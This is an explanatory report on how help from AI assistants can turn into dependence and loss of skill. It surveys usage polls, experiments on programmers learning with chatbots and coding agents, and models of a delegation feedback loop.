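# How Useful Help from AI Assistants Turns into Dependence

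## Reliance, dependence and the loss of skill: the basic terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and give advice in ordinary conversation. People use them mainly because the help is good. Researchers have begun to ask how regularly getting this help affects people, and in particular whether they can still do a task without the assistant.

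The worry about dependence is easiest to see between two people. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a mentor whose student brings a coding problem. The mentor explains the solution step by step. The student keeps returning with new problems, and the mentor eventually realises that the student is learning to ask for help rather than to code. The mentor then stops solving the problems and talks to the student about practice. Each request was reasonable on its own, and the first few answers were probably the right ones to give, but the repeated requests changed the mentor's mind.

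An assistant that handles each request separately does not take the sequence of requests into account. Liu and colleagues describe current systems as "short-term collaborators", extremely helpful in the moment but with no regard for how the help affects a person over time. This is slightly overstated as a description of every product, since some assistants now carry notes from earlier conversations into later ones. But an assistant can record that someone asked about loops on Monday and lists on Tuesday without assessing whether they have stopped learning.

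### How many people use assistants every day

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% of adults surveyed in February 2026 used chatbots daily, including 12% who used them several times a day and 4% who did so almost constantly. About half (51%) did not use them at all. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polls by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos.

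Pew's 24% and the 8% from a few weeks later are hard to reconcile, probably partly because the questions were worded differently. Pew asked people how often they generally use AI, whereas the early Epoch AI polls asked on how many days they had used it in the past week. Epoch AI warns in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that even small changes in wording may affect what people report. The upward trend is probably more reliable than any single figure.

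Use at work is rising too. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of US employees, found that 16% used AI daily in their jobs in August 2026 and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* put daily use at 10% a year earlier. Daily use varies widely by industry. It is 44% among employees in technology, 29% in finance, and between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

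All of these figures measure how often people use an assistant. They don't show how many daily users depend on one, and measuring that requires more precise terms than those of everyday speech.

### The terms

Reliance means using an assistant's output or judgement in place of one's own. Someone who has an assistant turn rough notes into meeting minutes is relying on it. The term is neutral, as it is when we say that someone relies on an accountant. Delegation is a narrower term that means asking for the finished result, such as the minutes themselves, rather than a hint or an explanation of what minutes should contain.

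Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 empirical papers on people who make decisions with AI advice, distinguishes the two because one can change without the other. A traveller with serious doubts about a translation app may still use it at a foreign pharmacy, having no other way to ask for medicine. Trust can also grow through familiarity alone. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship questions with a language model on five consecutive days. How competent and useful they found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had tailored its answers to them.

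Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong. For example, a cook overrelies by following a generated recipe that calls for a tablespoon of salt when it should call for a teaspoon. Overreliant users fail to check the output, and experimenters can test for this directly by planting answers they know are bad. Akbulut and colleagues did this at the end of their five-day study, using a task about alternative uses for a household item. They led participants to believe that a bonus depended partly on giving plausible suggestions, then looked at whether participants would accept impossible ones from the AI. The opposite error, under-reliance, means rejecting correct advice.

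Dependence is reliance that a person cannot easily suspend, because without it they perform much worse, stop trying or become distressed. An office worker who puts off every difficult email until the assistant is back online depends on it, even if the emails it helps write are good.

Cognitive offloading is the broadest of these terms and describes the oldest practice. It means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. The shopper gets less practice at memorising groceries, but few people would mind that. Offloading becomes a concern only when people needed to do the mental work themselves to keep or gain a skill.

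Deskilling is losing a skill one already had, through lack of practice. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) quotes a survey respondent, a programmer, who had noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent less time writing code and more time reviewing it. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because the assistant did the work that normally teaches it. A student in the same survey reported learning less but getting better grades since handing schoolwork to a chatbot. The programmer has an earlier level of skill to compare with and perhaps return to, but the student does not, and the better grades make it look as if the student is learning well.

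### Where the terms come apart

Much of the confusion about AI dependence comes from treating dependence and overreliance as the same thing. A bookkeeper who does every calculation in a spreadsheet and could no longer do the accounts by hand depends on the spreadsheet. But if its sums are always right, the bookkeeper is not overrelying on it, because there are no errors to accept. Someone who consults an AI assistant once a year about a tax return, and copies down a deduction that does not exist, is overrelying on the assistant but could easily stop using it. A more accurate tool would solve the taxpayer's problem but not the bookkeeper's, which it might worsen by removing the last reason to stay in practice.

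Raees and Papangelis point out that if a system is usually right, people who accept everything it suggests will score well without exercising any judgement. A good score therefore cannot show whether they would have caught a bad suggestion.

People can become more dependent on AI while growing less enthusiastic about it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed 114 American adults from 2024 to 2025. The participants' ratings of their own dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it faded. Their dependence was still low at the end, around 7 on a scale from 5 to 20. The pattern fits a familiar experience with other technology, which people find harder to do without even as it becomes less exciting.

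Dependence does not always involve losing a skill. Someone who has never known any Hungarian depends completely on a translation app in Budapest, but has not lost any skill by using it.

Researchers use these terms in different ways. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, a 2026 paper on AI companions (chatbots that people turn to for friendship or emotional support), treats reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. It uses this test because comfort is not correct or incorrect in the way a diagnosis is, and because a limit on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support is too much. This meaning is much closer to dependence than to a failure to check for wrong answers.

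### Two ways of measuring dependence

One way to find out whether people depend on an assistant is to take it away. Participants work on a set of tasks with the assistant, then continue without it. A comparison group that never had the assistant attempts the same final tasks. Without that group, a drop in performance shows very little, because nearly everyone does worse after losing a useful tool. The sign of dependence is that people who had the assistant do worse on the final tasks than people who never had it. Liu and colleagues ran experiments of this kind and also counted how often people skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping reflects willingness to try more than ability.

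Removal tests measure unaided performance, meaning how well someone does without the assistant, and they don't rely on people to judge themselves. A single session of 10 to 15 minutes can show an immediate effect but not a habit of several months, and a test score gives little indication of whether someone feels distressed without the tool.

The other approach is to give people questionnaires based on research into behavioural addiction. Scales for problematic internet use, smartphone use and gaming took their criteria from the diagnosis of substance-use disorders. These criteria include preoccupation, distress when the technology is unavailable, a need for more of it, loss of control, and damage to work or relationships. Researchers then rewrote the questions for chatbots. Suh and colleagues adapted one of these chatbot scales, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Their version has ten statements,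 which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover behaviour such as opening an assistant without meaning to, losing sleep over it, and hiding the extent of one's use from family or a therapist.

The scores were low, with an average of 1.62. Nearly a quarter of the 114 participants disagreed with every statement, and only seven averaged above the neutral midpoint. The sample probably understates the problem somewhat, because the 35 people who did not return for the follow-up were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition.

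Suh and colleagues dropped two of the scale's original statements, one about anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable and one about failed attempts to cut down, because a separate dependence scale in the same survey already covered both. Those two statements come closest to the idea of reliance that a person cannot suspend. The remaining statements measure a related concept that the researchers call problematic use, meaning engagement that people find hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of their lives.

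### Heavy use and disorder

Critics of these questionnaires argue that they risk classifying ordinary enthusiasm as an illness. Suh and colleagues cite Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, who warned before ChatGPT existed against treating frequent use of a technology as a problem when people can still control their use and function in daily life. More recent critics have said the same about "ChatGPT addiction". The warning seems right, because a translator who works with an assistant for six hours a day, then shuts the laptop and goes to dinner, has no disorder.

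Some researchers have built this objection into their methods. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower users, lists what does not count as dependency. It excludes exchanges of 30 to more than 100 messages on a complex task, and consultation across many areas of life, provided the user still functions independently. Calling the AI a friend does not count by itself either.

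The survey data support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among the participants surveyed by Suh and colleagues, frequency of use had a correlation of 0.44 with problematic use, so differences in frequency account for less than a fifth of the variation in problematic use scores. Using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties had a correlation of 0.69 with problematic use. The sample was small and the survey measured everything at the same time, so these correlations don't establish cause. They do suggest that hours or logins are a poor measure of problematic use.

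Yet the objection is about disorder, and people can lose skills without having one. The student whose grades are improving may sleep well, see friends and stop using the chatbot during the holidays, so a questionnaire based on addiction research would show no problem.

### How young adults describe it

Milton and colleagues asked users what AI dependence means to them, collecting written answers in the summer of 2025 from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but on average these 74 disagreed with the statements in the existing dependence scales. Both for them and for those who did not call themselves dependent, the typical answer to whether they would be unable to bear losing access was the strongest possible no.

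These young people may have been using the word "dependent" loosely, but their answers make it at least as likely that the scales were measuring something else. Participants talked first about habit. They took any question to the chatbot, and one described it as the first thing that came to mind. Those who called themselves dependent typically used it several times a day, while the rest typically used it several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the groups. Only five of the 74 mentioned companionship.

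They also said chatbots saved them time on dull work, which gradually changed what their jobs were. The programmer whose skills were fading felt pressure to move faster and wrote, understandably, that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment".

The last theme was delegation. Milton and colleagues use the term for both asking for a finished result and handing over the thinking itself, including learning, making decisions and handling emotions. One participant felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Another, who knew they wouldn't need the material from a course later, used the chatbot "to just get it over with".

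The researchers collected these short written answers from people they recruited through an online research platform and a newsletter for interns, so the answers cannot show how common such experiences are. People can also misjudge their own abilities in either direction, so feeling that a skill has atrophied does not establish that it has. In the survey, participants who called themselves dependent agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities. Some of them now felt they were losing those abilities, though the assistant had often given them exactly what they asked for. This raises the question of what follows when help and harm come through the same exchange, and neither the request nor the answer shows which is happening.

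## Why the same request can teach one person and replace another's skill

Programming is a good place to study this because researchers can compare the recorded requests, replies and finished code with what the person knows afterwards. Shen and Tamkin (2026) made that comparison in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had to learn something new in the middle of a job. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme.

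The new thing was Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Programmers use Trio to write code that can start one job, such as fetching a record, and work on others while it waits. All the participants had more than a year's experience with Python and wrote it at least once a week, but none had used Trio.

### One hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. After a short warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution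 to either task on request.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on finding bugs, reading code and explaining how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, so that syntax errors would not lower anyone's score.

Shen and Tamkin needed several attempts to find people who would work without AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about 25% did. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

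In the main study, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores between people (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would turn up only about once in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.01). With 26 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, and the usual formula gives a plausible range for d of roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

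Shen and Tamkin write that the gap "translates into a 17% score difference", but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. The higher figure probably comes from subtracting 50% from 67%, the average scores given in Anthropic's post about the study. But a chart in the same post puts the group without AI at about 65%, which fits the 15.4% figure. Shen and Tamkin revised the paper in February 2026, and their note on the changes lists typos in a table and a broken link but not this figure. The mismatch doesn't affect the statistical test, but it matters for headlines about a 17% loss of mastery, because a person who scores 50% instead of 65% has scored nearly a quarter less.

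The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading, which may be because participants without AI got more practice fixing errors. In the recordings, the median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median AI user ran into one. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others, such as forgetting the keyword that tells a program to wait for a result, came from misunderstanding the parts of Trio that the quiz covered. Most AI users had working code the first time they ran it, so they had little to debug. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but the explanation is plausible.

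The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.391). The assistant may still have saved time. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while every AI user finished it, so the 35-minute limit probably hides some of the saving. The software engineer Goedecke also points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that many AI users retyped the generated code by hand instead of pasting it. He calculates that, excluding the retypers, AI users were 25% faster. Retyping did not improve quiz scores.

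### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and identified six patterns of AI use, based on what people asked, how often they asked, and how much time they spent coding.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
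| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the assistant write everything and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with questions, ended by delegating all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

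The groups add up to 24 of the 26 AI users. One recording was missing, and Shen and Tamkin don't account for the other person.

The most telling comparison is between the four people who delegated and the two who generated code and then asked about it. Shen and Tamkin remark that their behaviour looked nearly the same, since both groups asked for finished code and put it into their files. But the people who delegated averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked follow-up questions averaged 86% and spent about four and a half extra minutes on them.

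The four people who came to rely on the assistant progressively show that how someone starts can be misleading. They began by asking one or two questions, much as the people who learned well did, but by the end they were delegating all the code. Shen and Tamkin attribute their low scores mainly to the second task, whose concepts these four never mastered. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, a programmer's detailed critique of the study, expresses surprise that the early questions seemed to make no difference, since the group scored no better than those who delegated from the beginning. With four people in each group, the difference between 35% and 39% is about one quiz point, too little to conclude that the questions were useless, although they did not prevent the low scores.

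A long conversation wasn't a sign of learning either. The people who kept sending their code back for repair ran into plenty of problems, but the assistant solved them. This group spent the most time and scored the lowest.

The twelve people in the three higher-scoring patterns averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. That is encouraging, but the comparison favors them because it sets the more successful half of the AI users against everyone in the other group.

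### How much weight the study can bear

Shen and Tamkin randomised access to the assistant, so the overall gap is good evidence that access caused lower scores in this setting. But they did not randomly assign the six patterns, and more curious or more able programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The 86% figure is an average of only two people. Anthropic says in its post that the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to test what people learn from AI help, also cautions that the results don't establish engagement as the cause, or a lasting loss of skill.

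It is harder to tell whether the loss lasts. Graham Lee, in sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, asks what the quiz would have shown a day or a week later, and whether answering questions about a library is the same as being able to use it. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, give a partial answer. They gave 55 computing students three problems in C to solve with either ChatGPT or web search. The ChatGPT users wrote better code than the web search users (89% against 69%) but remembered less about it immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). The memory gap was almost unchanged 48 hours later (39% against 52%).

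The two groups forgot at about the same rate, but the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with. After two days, 41% of them could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. This makes it harder to dismiss the gap Shen and Tamkin found as a passing effect of an immediate quiz, though two days is too short to show whether the gap would last over a career. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment with Python beginners that found no significant difference in retention, either immediately or a week later.

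A longer study had results consistent with the six patterns. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a trade-press report, Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič followed 32 undergraduates over ten weeks as they learned React, a library for building web pages. Students who used language models more for generating code and debugging tended to get lower final grades, while using them for explanations showed no significant harm. These results are also correlations, and students who are already struggling may ask for more code.

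*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* goes further and argues that the two groups were too different to compare. The people without AI apparently lacked even the code completion of an ordinary editor and were working against a clock, so the experiment compared having tools with not having them. This is a serious objection to the timings but a weaker one to the quiz result, because the group with the worse tools learned more. Still, better tools might have spared that group some of the errors they learned from, which could have narrowed the gap in quiz scores.

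The time pressure affected both groups. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, which gave nobody much reason to study Trio. One AI user wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy." Another said the time limit led them to put less effort than usual into understanding the library. With more time, participants might well have asked more questions. But plenty of real programming happens under a deadline, and the hurry makes the experiment more realistic for that kind of work.

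Goedecke accepts that people who delegate learn less from each task, but argues that working faster might make up for it by giving them more tasks to learn from. The results here don't support that argument. People who delegated scored 39%, against about 65% for those without AI, so they would have needed to complete about 1.7 times as many tasks to learn as much. They worked only about 1.3 times as fast. A much faster tool could make up the difference, provided that people still learned something from each task.

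### What the request leaves out

Suppose two developers, Ruth and Marek, both type "complete get_user_data", a request that one of Shen and Tamkin's participants sent. The assistant returns the same twelve lines to each.

Ruth and Marek ask an AI assistant for the same function. Ruth needs it for a script that will move some old customer records this weekend, after which she will delete the script. She has written dozens like it and has already spent half an hour trying to find out why her own version fails. She compares the assistant's version with hers and sees her mistake. Marek joined his team a month ago and needs the function for a service he will look after for the next two years, including when it breaks at night. He sends the request before he has finished reading the task and pastes in the answer without studying it. The assistant saves both of them time, but Marek needed to spend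 that time learning how the code works.

Whether a request teaches someone or replaces their skill depends on what they are trying to achieve, what they tried first, what they do with the answer, and whether they will need the skill later. The message contains none of this information. If Marek came back from lunch and asked why the function waits where it does, he would be doing what the people who scored 86% did, though he could reasonably skip this if he were leaving programming next month.

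*Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) notes that some students turn to a language model immediately, while others first attempt the problem alone. Both groups may send the same question, unless the students who tried it alone paste in their failed attempt.

The best evidence on what people do with the answer comes from an experiment that controlled this step. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, had 78 novices build a web application for choosing university courses. A third worked by hand and a third used Claude freely. The remaining third used the same model but had to explain how its code worked before they could insert it, and a second model graded the explanation. To pass, they had to do more than restate what a button did,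 for example by explaining why the application had to wait for the database.

Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away, planted a bug in everyone's program and gave them 30 minutes to fix it. Of those who had worked by hand, 69% succeeded, compared with 62% of those who had explained the code and only 23% of those who had used the AI freely. The two AI groups had built almost equally good applications. Because the people who had to explain the code were chosen at random, curiosity or talent cannot easily account for the difference, as they could for Shen and Tamkin's patterns.

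One weakness of the experiment is that the compulsory question and the planted bug both concerned how the code updated the application's stored data, so the people who had to explain the code had already practised the relevant topic. They also spent about 16 minutes longer on the application. A different bug might have produced a smaller gap, but people who ask for and receive the same code can still come away with very different abilities, depending on what happens next.

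Aims and future needs are harder to study, partly because people are often unsure of them. Goedecke observes that employers pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn. Delegating a task is efficient if it will never come up again. But a junior developer may not know which tasks will recur, and an employer who wants the feature by Friday may have no reason to consider it.

A longer conversation gives an assistant some clues. A follow-up question suggests interest, and a pasted attempt shows that the person tried first. The assistant can learn very little from silence, because a person who stops replying may have left or may be reading the code line by line.

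Even years of records may not show whether AI is teaching people or replacing their skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes people who use AI instead of practising from those who use it to complement practice, and notes that both can produce the same output. The data do not directly record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it in how people practised, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections.

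Among users with no link to the major in-person contests, which ban AI, stronger signs of this style of practice went with slower improvement. The difference was modest, about 6% of the average gain in rating. Yao found no clear relationship among users who had qualified for the contests. Among recent entrants to the main university contest, a larger shift towards this style of practice went with somewhat higher team scores, though the result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.055).

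Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI do their practice. That fits the data, but other explanations might too. People also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better at programming, and although Yao tests for this possibility, the records cannot rule it out. Still, the same signs of apparent AI use accompanied slower progress in one population and, if anything, better results in another.

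### When an agent writes the whole program

Shen and Tamkin's participants used a chat window, but many developers now use coding agents, which edit files directly, run the results and keep going until the task is done. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, since the person using one has to do even less.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by randomly giving 54 computing students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students built a web page for a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. They didn't know that questions about their code would follow.

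The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their code much less (d above 0.8). Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to add features using only the snippet chatbot. The agent users started from better programs but did only slightly better at extending them. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse.

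The experiment shows that the kind of AI help matters, but not how agent users compare with people working alone, since both groups had some help. It also suggests that an agent makes people's requests even less informative. Agent users sent about six messages each on the first task, half as many as the chatbot users. Nearly four-fifths of the agent users' messages were requirements copied from the task description, and 25 of the 27 agent users sent at least one. People who understood their programs well sent the same words as people who barely understood them.

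Students who already knew more about web programming produced better pages than novices when they used the chatbot. With the agent, the two groups produced pages of similar quality, although the more skilled students still understood theirs better. A teacher or manager who looked only at the finished pages would have missed this difference in understanding.

How people worked with the agent seemed to matter somewhat. Those who translated the requirements into programming terms before asking scored 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who copied the requirements, although the two groups had similar background knowledge. People who approved changes file by file also understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they knew more to begin with. Even these reviewers understood less than the average chatbot user. Balepur and colleagues rightly treat all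 these comparisons as exploratory, because some groups had only six or seven people.

Students who used the agent rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs, but they still preferred the agent. One chatbot user questioned the point of learning any of this when an AI could build the whole thing. That is a fair question about a page that nobody will maintain.

At work, somebody usually has to maintain the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of how developers work with agents, reports that developers who found monitoring agents more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), which examines teams that build such agents, uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely. Teams often accepted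 such code knowingly. "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward," one practitioner said. When a bug later appeared in code that nobody understood, some teams asked the agent to fix it.

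## How small, sensible choices add up to dependence

When a team asks an agent to fix code that nobody understands, the fix may well work. But the team learns nothing about the code, so the next bug goes to the agent too. Ordinary use of an assistant can follow the same pattern. A charity worker who writes funding applications might hand one to an assistant to save an afternoon, and so get a little less practice at writing them. The next application is then slightly slower and harder for her to write, which makes handing it over more attractive than it was the first time.

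*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) calls this circle the Delegation Feedback Loop and adds a step at the start, in which people delegate more readily as assistants become cheaper, quicker and more capable. The paper argues that none of the steps will reverse on its own. That seems too strong, since people who catch an assistant making mistakes have a reason to take work back. The paper also acknowledges that, although there is evidence for the separate steps, nobody has tested the whole loop by following people over time. Most existing studies are short or measure people only once, so *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) treats irreversible mental decline from AI use as a modelling hypothesis.

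The loop occurs only if delegating weakens the skill and the weaker skill leads to more delegating. If the charity worker always handed over the same half of her applications, her skill might decline to a certain point and stay there. Her reliance grows only if she responds to the decline by handing over more.

### Why unaided work can start to feel harder

People may delegate more even if their skill has not changed. Liu and colleagues found that participants gave up on problems more often after a short session with an assistant, and they suggest two possible reasons.

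The first is a shift in how long people think a task should take. If an assistant regularly finishes a job in seconds, doing it by hand begins to feel slow. Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to better circumstances until they seem normal. The charity worker once thought an afternoon was a reasonable time to spend on an application. Each one she hands to the assistant shortens the time she thinks the work should take, and after six months of instant drafts, the same afternoon feels wasted, though she writes as well as ever.

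The second is lost knowledge of one's own ability. People learn what they can do partly by struggling with things, so someone who delegates every difficult task has no results to judge by. They could overestimate themselves, in which case they will sooner or later attempt something too hard and find out, or they could underestimate themselves and keep handing over tasks without learning that they could have done them. If this is right, the misjudgments that last are mostly the ones that lead to more delegation.

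Liu and colleagues offer both as explanations for their results but did not test them separately. Either would probably raise the rate of giving up.

### A worked example

An example with numbers shows how the loop could build up over a year. All of the numbers are invented.

Suppose a person's tasks take between 0 and 60 minutes at full skill, spread evenly across that range. If their skill is s, where 1 is full skill, a task that takes x minutes at full skill takes them x/s minutes. A 30-minute task, for example, takes 40 minutes when s is 0.75. Asking the assistant and checking its answer takes 30 minutes for any task. To save time, the person delegates whenever x/s is more than 30, which is when x is more than 30 × s. The share of tasks they delegate is therefore 1 − s/2, or half of them at full skill.

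Each month, skill changes by −0.06 times the share delegated plus 0.02 times the share done alone:

change in s = −0.06(1 − s/2) + 0.02(s/2) = 0.04s − 0.06

In the first month this comes to −0.02. The loss then grows a little every month, because lower skill means more delegation.

| Month | Skill | Share delegated | Average time per task with the assistant available | Average time per task without it | Time saved by having it |
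|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 22.5 min | 30.0 min | 7.5 min |
| 3 | 0.94 | 53% | 23.0 min | 32.0 min | 9.0 min |
| 6 | 0.87 | 57% | 23.5 min | 34.6 min | 11.1 min |
| 9 | 0.79 | 61% | 24.1 min | 38.1 min | 14.0 min |
| 12 | 0.70 | 65% | 24.8 min | 42.9 min | 18.1 min |

Delegation rises by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points a month. Each decision to delegate is correct at the time, in the sense that the person hands over a task only when that gets it done faster.

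Most of the skill lost in the first year comes from the amount of delegation the person started with, rather than from the feedback. Someone who delegated exactly half their tasks all year, however rusty they became, would end with a skill of 0.76 instead of 0.70. The feedback matters more in the second year, when the same rules would take skill down to 0.22, compared with 0.52 for someone who kept delegating half. But a straight-line rule is probably too crude to trust over two years, since a neglected skill may well level off.

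The example can also include the first of Liu and colleagues' mechanisms. Suppose skill is intact, but unaided work feels 10% longer than it is. The person then hands over all tasks longer than about 27 minutes instead of 30, which raises the first month's loss of skill from 0.020 to 0.024.

### Why the user notices so little

Over the year, the average time per task with the assistant goes up by just over two minutes, or about 11 seconds a month, which hardly anyone would notice. The average without the assistant goes up by 13 minutes, but the person would see this only if the assistant became unavailable.

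The gap arises because no task takes more than 30 minutes when the assistant is available. Lost skill slows only the tasks that the person still does alone, which are the short ones. They have stopped doing the long tasks themselves, so they don't see the loss where it would be obvious.

Judging the assistant by how much time it saves would mislead the user further. In the example, it saves 7.5 minutes per task at the start and 18 after a year, so a fair-minded user would rate it more highly by then, even though the assistant has not improved. It saves more time because the user has become slower without it.

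A faster assistant would hide even the two minutes. Suppose asking and checking gets half a minute quicker every month, reaching 24 minutes by the end of the year. The average time per task with the assistant then falls from 22.5 minutes to about 21, so work seems to be improving. But the average without the assistant rises to about 46 minutes, and the person delegates 74% of their tasks. Because the faster assistant makes more tasks worth delegating, skill falls faster than with the slower one.

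Familiar work can hide the loss too. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models people who learn a little from tasks they do with AI and much more from tasks they do alone. It suggests that people may keep performing acceptably while their tasks stay the same, and the weakness may appear only when conditions change. The charity worker might manage for years with one funder's form, then struggle when a new funder wants to discuss the budget in person.

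Comparing themselves with colleagues may not help people notice either, because their colleagues may be changing at the same rate. Suh and colleagues point out that growing reliance is easier to miss when heavy AI use is becoming normal. Liu and colleagues compare the gradual change to the "boiling frog", which stays in the water because no single rise in temperature seems worth reacting to. The change can also be fast. Some of the programmers learning Trio went from asking questions to delegating all their code in about half an hour.

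### Rational addiction and short-sighted choice

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treat a good as addictive if past use makes current use more valuable. The assistant in the example fits this definition, since a year of use more than doubles the time it saves.

The "rational" part of Becker and Murphy's theory is harder to apply. They assume that people foresee how today's use will affect them and take it into account. Such a user would delegate less than the person in the example. If they handed over only the longest quarter of their tasks, those above 45 minutes, their skill would stay the same because the monthly loss and gain would cancel out. They would average 24.4 minutes per task, about two minutes more than the other person at the start, but their average would not rise. By the eleventh month they would be faster than the other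 person even with the assistant running, and before the end of the second year they would have spent less time in total.

Richard Herrnstein and Drazen Prelec gave a different account in *Melioration* (1991), proposing that people tend to pick whichever option is better at the moment, without considering how their choice will change how good the options are later. The person in the worked example does this, comparing 30 minutes with x/s without considering what will happen to s. This is a reasonable way to decide, since one more delegated task in a month of 40 lowers skill by 0.002, which adds less than a second to each later task, and few people would think to count that.

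Researchers could test which account fits real users better by telling people that their assistant will disappear in a month. Those who look ahead should start practising straight away, while those who choose by the immediate payoff should keep delegating until the last day.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out in general terms where the short-sighted version leads. They write skill as θ and the share of tasks delegated as p, both between 0 and 1, and use two equations:

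rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from practice, and Δpθ is what they lose through disuse. In the second, (1 − θ)² measures how badly the person performs, and (1 − θₐ)² measures how badly the assistant performs. People delegate more when the assistant does better work than they do, and less when it does worse. The constant Δ sets how fast skill decays, and κ sets how fast habits change. The factors in front keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

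If the share of tasks a person delegates never changes, their skill settles at a single level. If that share responds to results, they end up either with full skill and delegating nothing, or with no skill and delegating everything, depending on where they start. With the values that Huang and Vishnoi use for their illustrations, someone exactly as good as the assistant is on the dividing line between these outcomes when they delegate a third of their tasks. Delegating slightly more makes them drift towards handing over everything, while delegating slightly less lets them recover. Beginners are in more danger, because at low skill even modest delegation can put them on the wrong side of the line.

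Huang and Vishnoi also prove that people who start out worse than the assistant do better with it at first but eventually do worse than they would have without any AI. A more capable assistant makes delegating look like the better choice for longer and widens the range of starting points that lead to lost skill.

The proof generously assumes that anyone who keeps practising alone will approach perfection and so overtake any imperfect assistant. That may be reasonable for simple arithmetic, but on many other tasks, assistants already do better work than most people ever will, and a person might never overtake them in a working lifetime. Someone who relied on the assistant would then still perform worse unaided, but their work would not end up worse overall.

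Decline is also partly built into the equations, in which people learn nothing from delegating. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn something from the assistant's output, skill no longer fell to zero, but people could still get stuck at a low level. In the model by Jolakoski and colleagues, AI can either strengthen or weaken human reasoning, depending on the parameter values chosen.

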